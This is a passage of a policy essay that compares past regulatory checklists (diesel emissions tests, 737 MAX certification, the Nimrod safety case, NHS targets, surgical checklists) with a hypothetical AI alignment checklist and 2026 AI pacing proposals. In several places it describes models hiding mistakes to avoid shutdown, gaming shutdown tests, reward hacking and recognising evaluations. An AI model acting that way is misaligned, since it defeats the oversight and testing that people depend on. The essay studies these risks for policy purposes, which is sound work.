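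The lawful gap is probably the better guide to what most AI companies would do. An exception for engine protection is reasonable, and a shutdown test could reasonably include one that lets a model finish a dangerous operation before it stops. A company could stretch either exception a long way before anyone called it fraud. The harm also doesn't depend on whether the gap is legal. *Inadequate Diesel Vehicle Testing Results in 38,000 Global Fatalities Annually* (Dawid, 2017) describes research that attributes 38,000 deaths a year to diesel emissions above the certified limits, and Volkswagen's American cars can account for only a small share of them.

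Europe addressed this by testing cars on the road, which officials were already preparing to do before the scandal. Most of the groups that gave the ICCT its European data in 2014 belonged to the working group drafting the rules. Since September 2017, a new type of car has had to pass a drive of roughly 90 to 120 minutes on public city, country and motorway roads, with portable instruments attached. The route and traffic vary, so the manufacturer can't tune the engine to one known sequence of speeds.

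The law at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx on the road, and from 2020 it allowed 1.43 times. A car at the second ceiling would emit about 80% less than the 2014 average of seven times the limit. That figure compares a legal maximum with an old measurement, so it isn't an estimate of how much the air improved, but diesels approved under the road test are much cleaner in normal use than their predecessors. However, a drive counts only if the temperature, altitude and driving style fall within set ranges, which manufacturers know.

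The closest AI equivalent of a road test would be watching models do real work for customers. A regulator could do that only once a model is on sale, which is too late for a checklist that governs training.

### How Boeing certified the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

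Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which made the nose rise too easily in some manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal part of the tail. It relied on a single sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, then pushed it down again after the pilots corrected it. FAA (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the redesigned aircraft.

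One reason nobody stopped this during certification is that the FAA doesn't check every part of a new aircraft itself. Its staff make some of the judgments about whether designs comply, and it authorises a unit of the manufacturer's employees to make the rest on its behalf. Those employees know the aircraft better than any official, but Boeing pays their salaries.

After the crashes, the FAA set up a panel with specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. According to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel found that the FAA couldn't have properly assessed the work on MCAS because it had "limited involvement" and didn't know enough about what the system did. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing staff who did the FAA's work. Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international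 experts* adds that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the aircraft.

Boeing's description of MCAS also helped it escape attention. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces this to a meeting in 2013. Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and more pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system and to use the name MCAS only internally. One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed. Boeing had a strong reason to keep training short because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator sessions. Pilots then flew the MAX without having heard of MCAS.

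This is a variant of definition narrowing. The regulations stayed the same, but Boeing changed its description of MCAS so that an old approval seemed to cover it. The new description had some basis, since MCAS did extend speed trim. An AI company could similarly describe a new training method as a refinement of one that had already passed, and its engineers might partly believe this.

MCAS also changed while its description stayed mild. The panel's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) recounts that Boeing first designed it for high-speed turns and later modified it for low speeds, where the tail has to move much further to have the same effect. This change made a relatively benign system "much more aggressive". The panel suggests that poor communication may be one reason nobody dealt with the consequences.

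### Following each rule and missing the whole

The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved design has to show compliance only for the changed parts and whatever they affect. The international panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, and that it worked well for separate changes. But the rule did not adequately cover the cumulative effect of many changes, how systems interact or how pilots respond. Reuters quotes the panel's finding that MCAS was never evaluated "as a complete and integrated function" in the documents Boeing gave the FAA.

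Boeing had relied on guidance that assumed pilots would recognise a malfunctioning system and react within seconds. But a failed sensor set off several alarms at once, and the crew had to work out which one mattered while the nose kept dropping. The panel recommended reviewing the standards for reaction time. It also stated more generally that "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety".

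An alignment checklist could have the same gap. A model might report honestly in the honesty test and stop when told to in the shutdown test, but still conceal a serious mistake when admitting it would get the model shut down. A regulator who tests six items only separately leaves all 15 pairs untested.

Developers would also want their own Changed Product Rule. After a model has passed, the company will make a better version and ask to repeat only the tests that the changes affect. This is harder to justify for models than for aircraft. Aviation engineers can list the parts of an aircraft and trace most of the connections between them, although they missed some in the MAX. Further training can alter any of the numbers in a model, and nobody can say in advance which behaviours will stay the same. That is a good argument for repeating the whole checklist, even though it is more expensive.

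The two inquiries disagree about what went wrong with oversight. The House committee's report, written by the Democratic majority's staff, describes "regulatory capture", meaning the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to supervise. The panel took no position on whether delegation is desirable. It recommended looking at whether the process could be made less bureaucratic, because bureaucracy may have kept engineers from talking to officials. If the panel is right, an AI regulator could let companies' engineers judge compliance as long as officials stay in close contact with them, but that contact is part of the problem if the committee is right. The 2013 meeting supports the committee, since better procedures would not have helped much while Boeing was choosing words to avoid questions. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*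 (2019) reports that the panel itself found Boeing's briefings to regulators inadequate.

Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee accepted this but argued that two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft in less than five months proved that the rules were "fundamentally flawed". The crashes alone don't quite prove this, because the rules had also covered many aircraft that didn't crash. But it is hard to dispute that compliance was much weaker evidence about the MAX than the FAA had assumed.

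The FAA was also slow to withdraw its approval. Nine days after the first crash, it ordered airlines to give pilots revised instructions but let the aircraft keep flying. An internal FAA analysis then estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA did not ground the MAX until three days after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so. A regulator that has certified a product risks some of its own reputation if the product fails, and an AI regulator that had just lifted a halt would risk at least as much.

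### The Nimrod safety case

Some specialists now recommend safety cases for AI. The first two examples didn't involve one, but the best-known failure of a safety case concerns the Nimrod, a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and exploded. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who later became a judge, led an independent inquiry, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009.

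The fire most likely started when fuel overflowed during the refuelling and reached a very hot air pipe. Designers had put the pipe there in about 1969, and later modifications made the danger worse. British rules introduced in 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft, and one for the Nimrod was already being prepared. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases. A project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, as Pennington notes in *Normalisation of Deviance*.

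The Nimrod safety case centred on a list of hazards, each of which somebody had to assess and then close. BAE Systems left 40% of them "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to Haddon-Cave's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Some hazards were both, so between 40% and 70% of the list was unfinished. The unfinished hazards included Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot pipe.

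At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how much was still open. The Ministry's team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off without reading any of them. The Ministry's team later had to deal with the outstanding hazards and classified H73 as "Tolerable", which closed the item although nobody had made the aircraft any safer.

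The entries were often wrong. After the review, the Ministry created a regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, whose *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* compares several of the entries with the aircraft.

| What the safety case claimed | What was true |
|---|---|
| The area had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only during engine start | It was routinely in use during flight |
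| Insulation kept the surface of the pipe cooler | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and about one a fortnight by 2006 |

An engineer who maintained Nimrods could have corrected most of this table in an afternoon. But the people at the Nimrods' base had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. They could get full access only from one particular computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

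Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case a "lamentable job from start to finish" and the process of producing it essentially a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise. He explained that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. When people are already certain of the conclusion, they treat writing the argument for it as clerical work and an open hazard as unfinished paperwork. This should worry alignment researchers, because people can behave this way without a huge commercial incentive. An AI company whose last five models caused no disaster could easily come to regard the sixth as safe anyway.

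In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted "full responsibility" for its more specific failings.

A safety case can therefore fail in the same way as a checklist. The Nimrod safety case rested on a list, and those responsible wanted to finish it. Under an alignment checklist, the equivalent would be a last item that has held up training for months. A committee could reclassify the remaining failures as tolerable, with each member assuming that another had read the evidence. An independent adviser who doesn't read the reports would not prevent this.

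### What Haddon-Cave wanted instead

Haddon-Cave still supported the use of safety cases. In his 2017 speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he called them "invaluable" when used properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of setting out to prove that the aircraft was safe. He also wanted them to be short and to involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to his statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009).

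The speech opens with a joke about a convent school. A nun leaves a note by a bowl of apples telling pupils to take only one because God is watching. By the chocolate chip cookies, a pupil leaves another note that reads "Take all you want. God is watching the apples." An auditor who looks only at documents similarly leaves everything else unwatched. The speech quotes a former railway inspector who had given evidence to the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash and had complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Much of what went wrong with the Nimrod's safety case was thus familiar to British safety specialists before XV230 exploded.

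Some of the advice is difficult to apply to AI. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases written in-house because the Ministry had relied on contractors to do its thinking, and because aircrew have a strong personal interest in not crashing. A frontier developer both builds and runs its models, so employees who write its safety case will know the system well, but they will also work for the company that wants to resume training. A British general who needed an honest account of the Nimrod could ask the crews at the base. The closest equivalent for an AI model may be the researchers who use it every day, and their employer could discourage them from answering.

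The cases also differ in what anyone could have known. Fuel burns when it touches a hot enough pipe, and mechanics had recorded leaks for decades, so a competent reader could have seen from existing records that H73 was not tolerable. Alignment researchers have no comparable physics and no long record of accidents, so even a reviewer who reads every page carefully might be unable to tell whether an item should be open or closed.

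### What inquiries cannot show

Governments open inquiries after disasters, so it is hard to learn from them how often a rule works. The international panel on the 737 MAX credited the FAA's certification process with a major role in a record of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years, and one airline passenger death in the United States in more than ten years. The process that missed MCAS had also approved most of the aircraft behind those figures. Pilots, mechanics and earlier crash investigations also contributed to this record, but it would not be apparent from reading about the MAX alone.

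Inquiries can also exaggerate how much a particular failing matters. Suppose 100 military aircraft have safety cases, 60 of them poor and 40 good. Three aircraft with poor safety cases crash, and so does one with a good safety case. Investigators would find poor paperwork in three of the four crashes and might reasonably blame it. But poor paperwork doubled the risk of a crash from 2.5% to 5%, and 57 of the 60 aircraft with poor safety cases didn't crash. Haddon-Cave thought the shortcomings of the Nimrod's safety case were common in military safety cases, and most of those aircraft didn't crash. Other protections, such as sound design and alert crews, may have made up for the poor paperwork, but an AI checklist might not have other protections behind it.

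Hindsight is another problem. The House committee received an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and Haddon-Cave's team went back over 30 years of the Nimrod's history. With that much material, investigators could probably find ignored warnings and careless signatures in many projects that ended well.

The diesel research is better evidence about frequency, because the ICCT measured ordinary cars from many manufacturers without waiting for one to fail. It found that certified diesels normally had high emissions on the road, which an inquiry into Volkswagen alone could not have shown. This research was possible because anyone can buy or rent a car and attach instruments to it. Outsiders can similarly rent access to a finished AI model, but only the developer can examine one that is still in training.

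## Measured effects of targets and checklists in hospitals

The inquiries into diesel cars, the 737 MAX and the Nimrod began after something had gone wrong. Hospitals record deaths whether or not anyone suspects a problem, so researchers can also look for benefits. They have done this for England's four-hour limit on emergency waits and for the surgical safety checklist.

### How hospitals gamed the four-hour target

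From 2001, the government gave each National Health Service (NHS) trust in England, a local body that runs hospitals or ambulances, a star rating that depended heavily on a few key targets. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the system "targets and terror" because managers of trusts that did badly faced public shaming and could lose their jobs. From December 2004, English emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. The government relaxed this to 95% in 2010.

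Reported results improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Ambulance trusts, which had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, improved almost as much.

Some of this was gaming. Official investigators found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times, leaving a suspicious spike in the records at eight minutes. Trusts also applied the definition of a life-threatening emergency differently, to fewer than 10% of calls in some places and more than 50% in others. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of treating them within four hours. Doctors reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period that counted towards the target. Officially, 96% of patients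 left within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had.

The worst case was an eye clinic that met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count toward the target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

Bevan and Hood couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the figures. Official figures for March 2003 showed that almost nobody in England had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which didn't have star ratings, the shares were 10%, 16% and 22%. The comparison is encouraging, but the English figures came from the trusts whose ratings depended on them.

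### Fewer deaths despite the gaming

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) examined what happened to patients in 24.7 million visits to 184 English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, using visit records linked to official death records. Waiting times show a very large spike just before four hours, which is absent from the data of a major American hospital.

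No systematic records of waits exist from before the target, so Gruber and colleagues had to estimate what the graph would look like without the target. They assumed that it affected only patients who left between three hours and six hours 40 minutes after arriving, and used the data on either side to draw a smooth curve across that range. They then did the same for admissions and deaths, adjusting for the target's effect on which patients leave before four hours.

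| Outcome | Estimated effect of the target |
|---|---|
| Wait, for all patients in the affected range | 21 minutes shorter (8%) |
| Wait, for patients who moved from after four hours to before | 59 minutes shorter |
| Chance of admission to hospital | 4.6 percentage points higher (12%) |
| Length of hospital stay and number of procedures | No significant change |
| Cost of treatment over 30 days | About 5% higher |
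| Deaths within 30 days | 0.4 percentage points lower (14%) |
| Deaths within a year | About 3% lower |

Doctors seem to have gamed the target by admitting many of the extra patients mainly to stop the clock, since those patients received little additional care on the wards. Even so, fewer patients died. The version that Gruber and colleagues published in 2023 has the same estimates of 21 minutes and 14%. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, the Institute for Fiscal Studies' summary of an earlier draft, estimates that the target prevented around 15,000 deaths in 2012–13.

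Either the shorter waits or the extra admissions could have saved these lives. To separate the two effects, Gruber and colleagues compared 36 groups of diagnoses. For more serious conditions, the target reduced waits and deaths by more, but didn't increase admissions by more. When the wards were crowded, the target added fewer admissions, but deaths fell by about the same amount. The shorter waits therefore probably account for most of the fall in deaths.

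An analysis of the final digits of the recorded waits suggested that staff had miscoded less than 1% of them, so false times probably don't explain much of the spike. In 2011–12, nearly a quarter of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, even though a hospital that missed it in a given week was fined about $300 for each late patient that week, more than twice the average payment for a patient. Hospitals willing to falsify their records would presumably have falsified enough of them to avoid the fines.

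The estimate of deaths is less certain than the estimate of waits because it assumes that staff didn't choose which patients to hurry along according to their chances of survival. On one measure of past illness, the patients they hurried were slightly sicker than the rest, which would make the target look less beneficial than it was, but hospital records don't contain everything a doctor sees. The study also leaves out harm to people who never reached the emergency department because their ambulance was stuck outside another one. Open Forum reports that a study of 16 Australian hospitals found less crowding under a similar rule but did not settle whether the rule affected deaths within 30 days.

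According to NHS England's *Impact of CRS on national AE timeseries* (2023), 14 trusts worked to other measures instead of the four-hour target from May 2019 to May 2023. Comparing deaths there with deaths at other trusts may be a more direct test, though the pandemic would complicate it.

Bevan and Hood's examples are compatible with Gruber and colleagues' estimates. Hospitals gamed the target, sometimes with terrible results, but it still seems to have saved lives overall, which a list of abuses could not have shown.

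### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Staff check the patient's identity and the site of the operation, introduce themselves, confirm that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics and count the sponges and needles.

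*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, and found that the death rate nearly halved. Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist, and from July 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes in 101 hospitals before and after each introduced a checklist.

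| | Eight pilot hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Evidence that staff used the list | Six safety steps that researchers tracked were all done in 57% of operations, up from 34% | Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations |
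| Source of outcomes | A trained data collector at each hospital, who followed patients through their charts and clinical staff | Administrative health records |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. Specialists have offered several explanations, and more than one could be true.

One explanation is that staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without really using the list. Atul Gawande, a surgeon whose team helped develop it, argues this in *When checklists work and when they don't*. He compares the study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. In the United Kingdom, almost all hospitals reported adopting the checklist, but observers found that staff followed its critical elements in only 9% of cases. Gawande also thinks three months was too soon to look for an effect. American veterans' hospitals gave their teams a day of training, and their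 death rates began to fall only after three months. Across 74 of those hospitals, deaths eventually fell by 18% compared with a control group. However, 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals did run an educational programme or make some other special effort to introduce the list.

Another explanation is that the study was too small to detect a modest benefit. If the true death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a simple comparison would need about 290,000 operations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, nearly three times as many as Ontario had. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. They rule out an effect as large as the pilot's, but a 9% fall would still be worth having for such a cheap measure. Administrative records are also less reliable than patients' charts for counting complications, though they are unlikely to miss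 a death.

Later in 2014, Urbach and colleagues gave a third explanation in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, arguing that the early studies had probably overstated the benefit. The reported halving of deaths exceeded the combined effect of the list's individual steps, many of which had been standard practice in North America for years. Staff may also have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching. Some other studies are biased in the list's favour because teams tend to skip it in emergencies, so the patients with completed checklists were already less likely to die.

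The pilot's figures give some support to this view. In its four high-income hospitals, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that could easily be chance. One hospital did all six tracked steps in 94% of operations both before and after it adopted the checklist, yet its complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork might explain that drop, but so might something unrelated to the checklist. Later reviews have not settled the matter. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, found that three meta-analyses all linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but rated confidence in their results "critically low".

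The checklist probably helps somewhat when teams use it properly, but less than the pilot suggested. Whichever of these explanations is right, Ontario's health ministry could learn very little about patients from hearing that hospitals had used the list in 98% of operations.

### When a list helps

Two rules are too few to show exactly what makes a list work, but four conditions seem to have helped. The sample alignment checklist mostly fails to meet them.

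| Condition | Four-hour target | Surgical checklist | Sample alignment checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item is close to the outcome | Yes | For some items | Rarely, with reward hacking the closest |
| Staff believe in it | Some did | Probably in the pilot, less clearly in Ontario | Uncertain |
| Failure soon becomes visible | Yes, within weeks | Yes, within weeks | Only for some failures |
| Someone records outcomes separately | Yes | Yes | No, for the worst failures |

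The first condition may explain why gaming did so little damage to the four-hour target. Long waits are dangerous in themselves. *Scoping review of the effectiveness of 10 high-impact initiatives* cites British research that found one extra death for every 82 admitted patients who waited more than six to eight hours for a bed. A doctor who hurries a patient through only to please a manager still shortens that patient's wait, but a developer that trains a model only to pass a shutdown test may not make it more likely to comply with shutdown elsewhere. Reward hacking comes closest to meeting the condition, because an inspector can look for it in the work a model does for customers. Interpretability is further from meeting it, since understanding a model makes nobody safer until someone acts on what they learn.

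Staff belief in an item seems to matter more when the item is further from the outcome. Gruber and colleagues quote a medical student who complained that managers cared about the clock and not about the man having a heart attack, but patients still benefited from the target. A surgical team that recites the checklist without listening gets much less from it. The pilot hospitals had a local leader and the support of management, whereas many in Ontario may have adopted the list because they had to. AI companies employ many researchers who care deeply about alignment, an advantage that a regulator shouldn't waste. But those researchers could still think an official test measures alignment poorly, and they would then have little reason to do more than pass.

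Surgeons and emergency doctors also learn of many failures within a month. Users of an AI model may notice within hours that it has cheated on a programming task. But a model might not show a tendency to resist shutdown until it is capable enough to succeed.

The fourth condition is probably the most important, and the sample checklist fails it most clearly. Gruber and colleagues used national death records, which hospitals couldn't alter as they could their waiting times. Urbach and colleagues also used administrative records, so they didn't need to trust what hospitals said about their use of the checklist. Nobody keeps a comparable record of harm from AI, and developers decide much of what outsiders hear about their models' behaviour. A public register of incidents would help with common failures, but it couldn't record a catastrophe until one had happened.

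Even a complete register might not be enough to measure a checklist's effect, because there are so few frontier models. Suppose a checklist halved the share of models that cause a serious incident, from 10% to 5%. Researchers would need about 430 models with the checklist and 430 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the checklist applied worldwide, they could only compare models from before and after its introduction, which is the weakness of both surgical studies.

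Shorter waits for millions of patients can outweigh serious harm to a few dozen at an eye clinic, but progress on other alignment problems can't make up for neglecting one that could cause a catastrophe on its own.

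## Proposed safeguards and the arguments over them

Nobody has run an alignment checklist, so proposals to strengthen or replace one rest mostly on predictions of how companies and officials would behave. These predictions are weaker evidence than measurements of hospital deaths or road pollution, and the people making them often have a stake or a firm prior view. Dario Amodei runs a company that would be bound by a law he proposed. Several of his critics belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that fears an AI takeover. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that even people who care only about preventing catastrophe should oppose a pause.

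Much of the debate since the summer of 2026 has concerned "pacing", or choosing how fast frontier AI advances. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, report that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking for the tools to do this. They also note that the industry hasn't agreed on what would count as paced research.

### Whether safety cases should decide

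In one popular version of pacing, a company that wants to deploy a model must convince outside auditors that it won't cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors aren't convinced, the company stops development until it has dealt with their concerns. Writing on behalf of the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues against this approach in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*.

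Westover mainly objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement, the cases would be confusing and controversial, and companies would face great pressure to proceed. Westover expects a kind of safetywashing or regulatory capture, in which companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

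Someone who can't describe an argument that would show a model is safe probably can't write a checklist of tests that would show it either. A checklist does move most of the judgement to the drafting stage, before officials know whose model they will assess. That makes favouritism harder, but a drafting mistake then applies to every company.

Westover also thinks safety cases would stop companies too late. Even with a magic box that correctly predicted whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, companies that relied on the box alone could still build a dangerous model, keep it undeployed and have it stolen. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. A checklist that takes effect during a halt avoids most of this problem because developers have already stopped. But, as Westover argues of safety cases, it would give companies less reason to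 run tests in which their models might misbehave, because every bad result would be evidence against them.

Buhl and colleagues argued in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) that safety cases could support both companies' own decisions and government regulation, though they thought much work remained before safety cases could be relied on heavily. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) want developers to learn more from industries that have long used safety cases. Haddon-Cave called them invaluable even after the Nimrod review. A safety case makes a company set out its whole argument, including the assumptions, so that a reviewer can challenge it. OpenAI's safety-case guidelines rely on the same idea.

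Even the AI Futures Project has been more favourable. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (August 2026) described a maximum level of risk, enforced by outside assessors, as their best guess at the ideal system. Companies would then have a reason to choose a safer method even if it were ten times less efficient. Their example limit is a 1% existential risk per month, or about 11% a year. No assessor could currently tell whether a company was at 1% or 0.1%, and the group warned that the system would need preparation and might be hard to run competently. Westover's title includes "right now", so the disagreement seems to be mainly about timing.

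A lot depends on what reviewers do when a case neither convinces nor alarms them. If they refuse by default, ignorance prolongs the halt, which Westover also worries about. If they approve by default, Westover's main prediction will probably come true. The Nimrod's reviewers approved, and they were under far less commercial pressure than an AI regulator would be.

### Amodei's proposals for a law

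In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed an oversight system based on the FAA. An outside body would test every AI model above a computing-power threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

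In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei cites bank supervision, where officials sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for a law and has since begun working with them.

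*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei's November essay, outlines a law with five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI improving itself, and pacing. According to the text quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could stop a training run or a release through a defined process meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

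Amodei wants to stop models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, though he isn't proposing a checklist, since he considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) calls the combined powers something close to a licence to train. An agency with those powers would have to decide what counts as a matching improvement, and writing that down would create a set of pass conditions and pressure to game them.

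Lifland supports the first three principles and agrees that the government should be able to block models, but thinks risk assessment currently can't avoid contested judgement calls. The fourth principle needs less judgement. It would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An inspector can check a date fairly easily, but a company could make many small improvements and argue that none was significant. Lifland estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, on the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement.

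Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to the September plan, arguing that bank regulators have an effect only when serious government penalties back them. The November outline partly meets this objection by letting the government stop a run. But Anthropic's evaluators have no such power behind them until a legislature passes something similar.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed every rule. This could reduce gaming, since a company that has passed a test would still have a reason to ask whether its model was safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but thinks it is not enough on its own. Liability is weakest for the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

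### Limiting computing power instead

A government could also slow AI down without assessing whether any model is safe. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and whether the output feeds into training. Staff and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

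In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts by using 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year.

Hours of chip time are much easier to count than solved alignment problems, but companies can game how those hours are sorted into capabilities and safety work. Larsen and Dean concede that capabilities work is hard to define crisply. Training a model not to cheat on programming tasks, for example, also makes it a better programmer. Suppose a company at the 15% limit on capabilities research relabels more of that research, using another 10% of its computing power, as safety work. It could do this without falsifying any log entries, and its actual share of capabilities research would be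 25%, two-thirds above the cap.

Larsen and Dean try to prevent this by counting anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. But under this strict definition, alignment research that makes models more useful would have to compete with product improvements for the same 15%, and managers might drop the research first.

Lifland and colleagues suggest a rule that avoids having to define safety work precisely. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to run models for customers and 25% for safety work, leaving 5% for everything else. It would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work. The auditor wouldn't need to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a company that disguised a valuable advance as safety research would be giving it to its competitors. However, foreign competitors would get it too, and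 the company could try to avoid publishing capabilities work by using any exception for dangerous information.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but calls them "fairly easy to game". They may also lose force over time. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that better algorithms make any computing power that escapes a restriction more potent, and that algorithmic research is harder to monitor than chips. A company that can't use more chips has every reason to get more out of the ones it has. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself.)

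Officials would also have to decide when to lift a cap. Larsen and Dean expect a year's delay to be insufficient and want governments to use it to adopt a more durable policy. Westover hopes for an international ban on AI until there is "a science of how to safely build powerful AI", but somebody would have to judge when that science existed. Input limits therefore postpone writing pass conditions, though officials could use the time to draft and try some tests. The logs would also be useful during a halt because they would make it harder for a company that had promised to stop frontier training to continue in secret.

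### Making a list harder to game

If a government adopted a checklist, it could start by publishing each pass condition before developers submitted models, and apply later changes only to later rounds. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial's main outcome in advance. This rule addresses definition narrowing. Anthropic adopted a version of it when it promised to define each safety level early, but later abandoned the promise. Under this rule, officials would have to wait until the next round to correct any mistakes.

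The rule's weak point is that companies test their own models long before any official does, so they could lobby for wording that their models already satisfy, which the rule would then protect. Officials could require companies to hand over their internal test results before drafting began, and would also have to publish every later interpretation of the wording.

A held-out test uses tasks that the developer hasn't seen and can't train toward. This makes memorisation harder, and would have exposed a model that had learned only the standard blackmail scenarios. Lifland and colleagues want some private benchmarks for measuring capability for much the same reason. Officials can publish the definition and a few sample tasks while keeping the rest secret. But examiners then have to keep writing new tasks, and outsiders can't find faulty ones as they did with SWE-bench Verified. A company that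 failed would reasonably ask to see the evidence. Running the test on the company's own servers could also let it record the questions. The most serious weakness is that a model may still recognise that it is being tested, since new questions don't necessarily make the situation look real.

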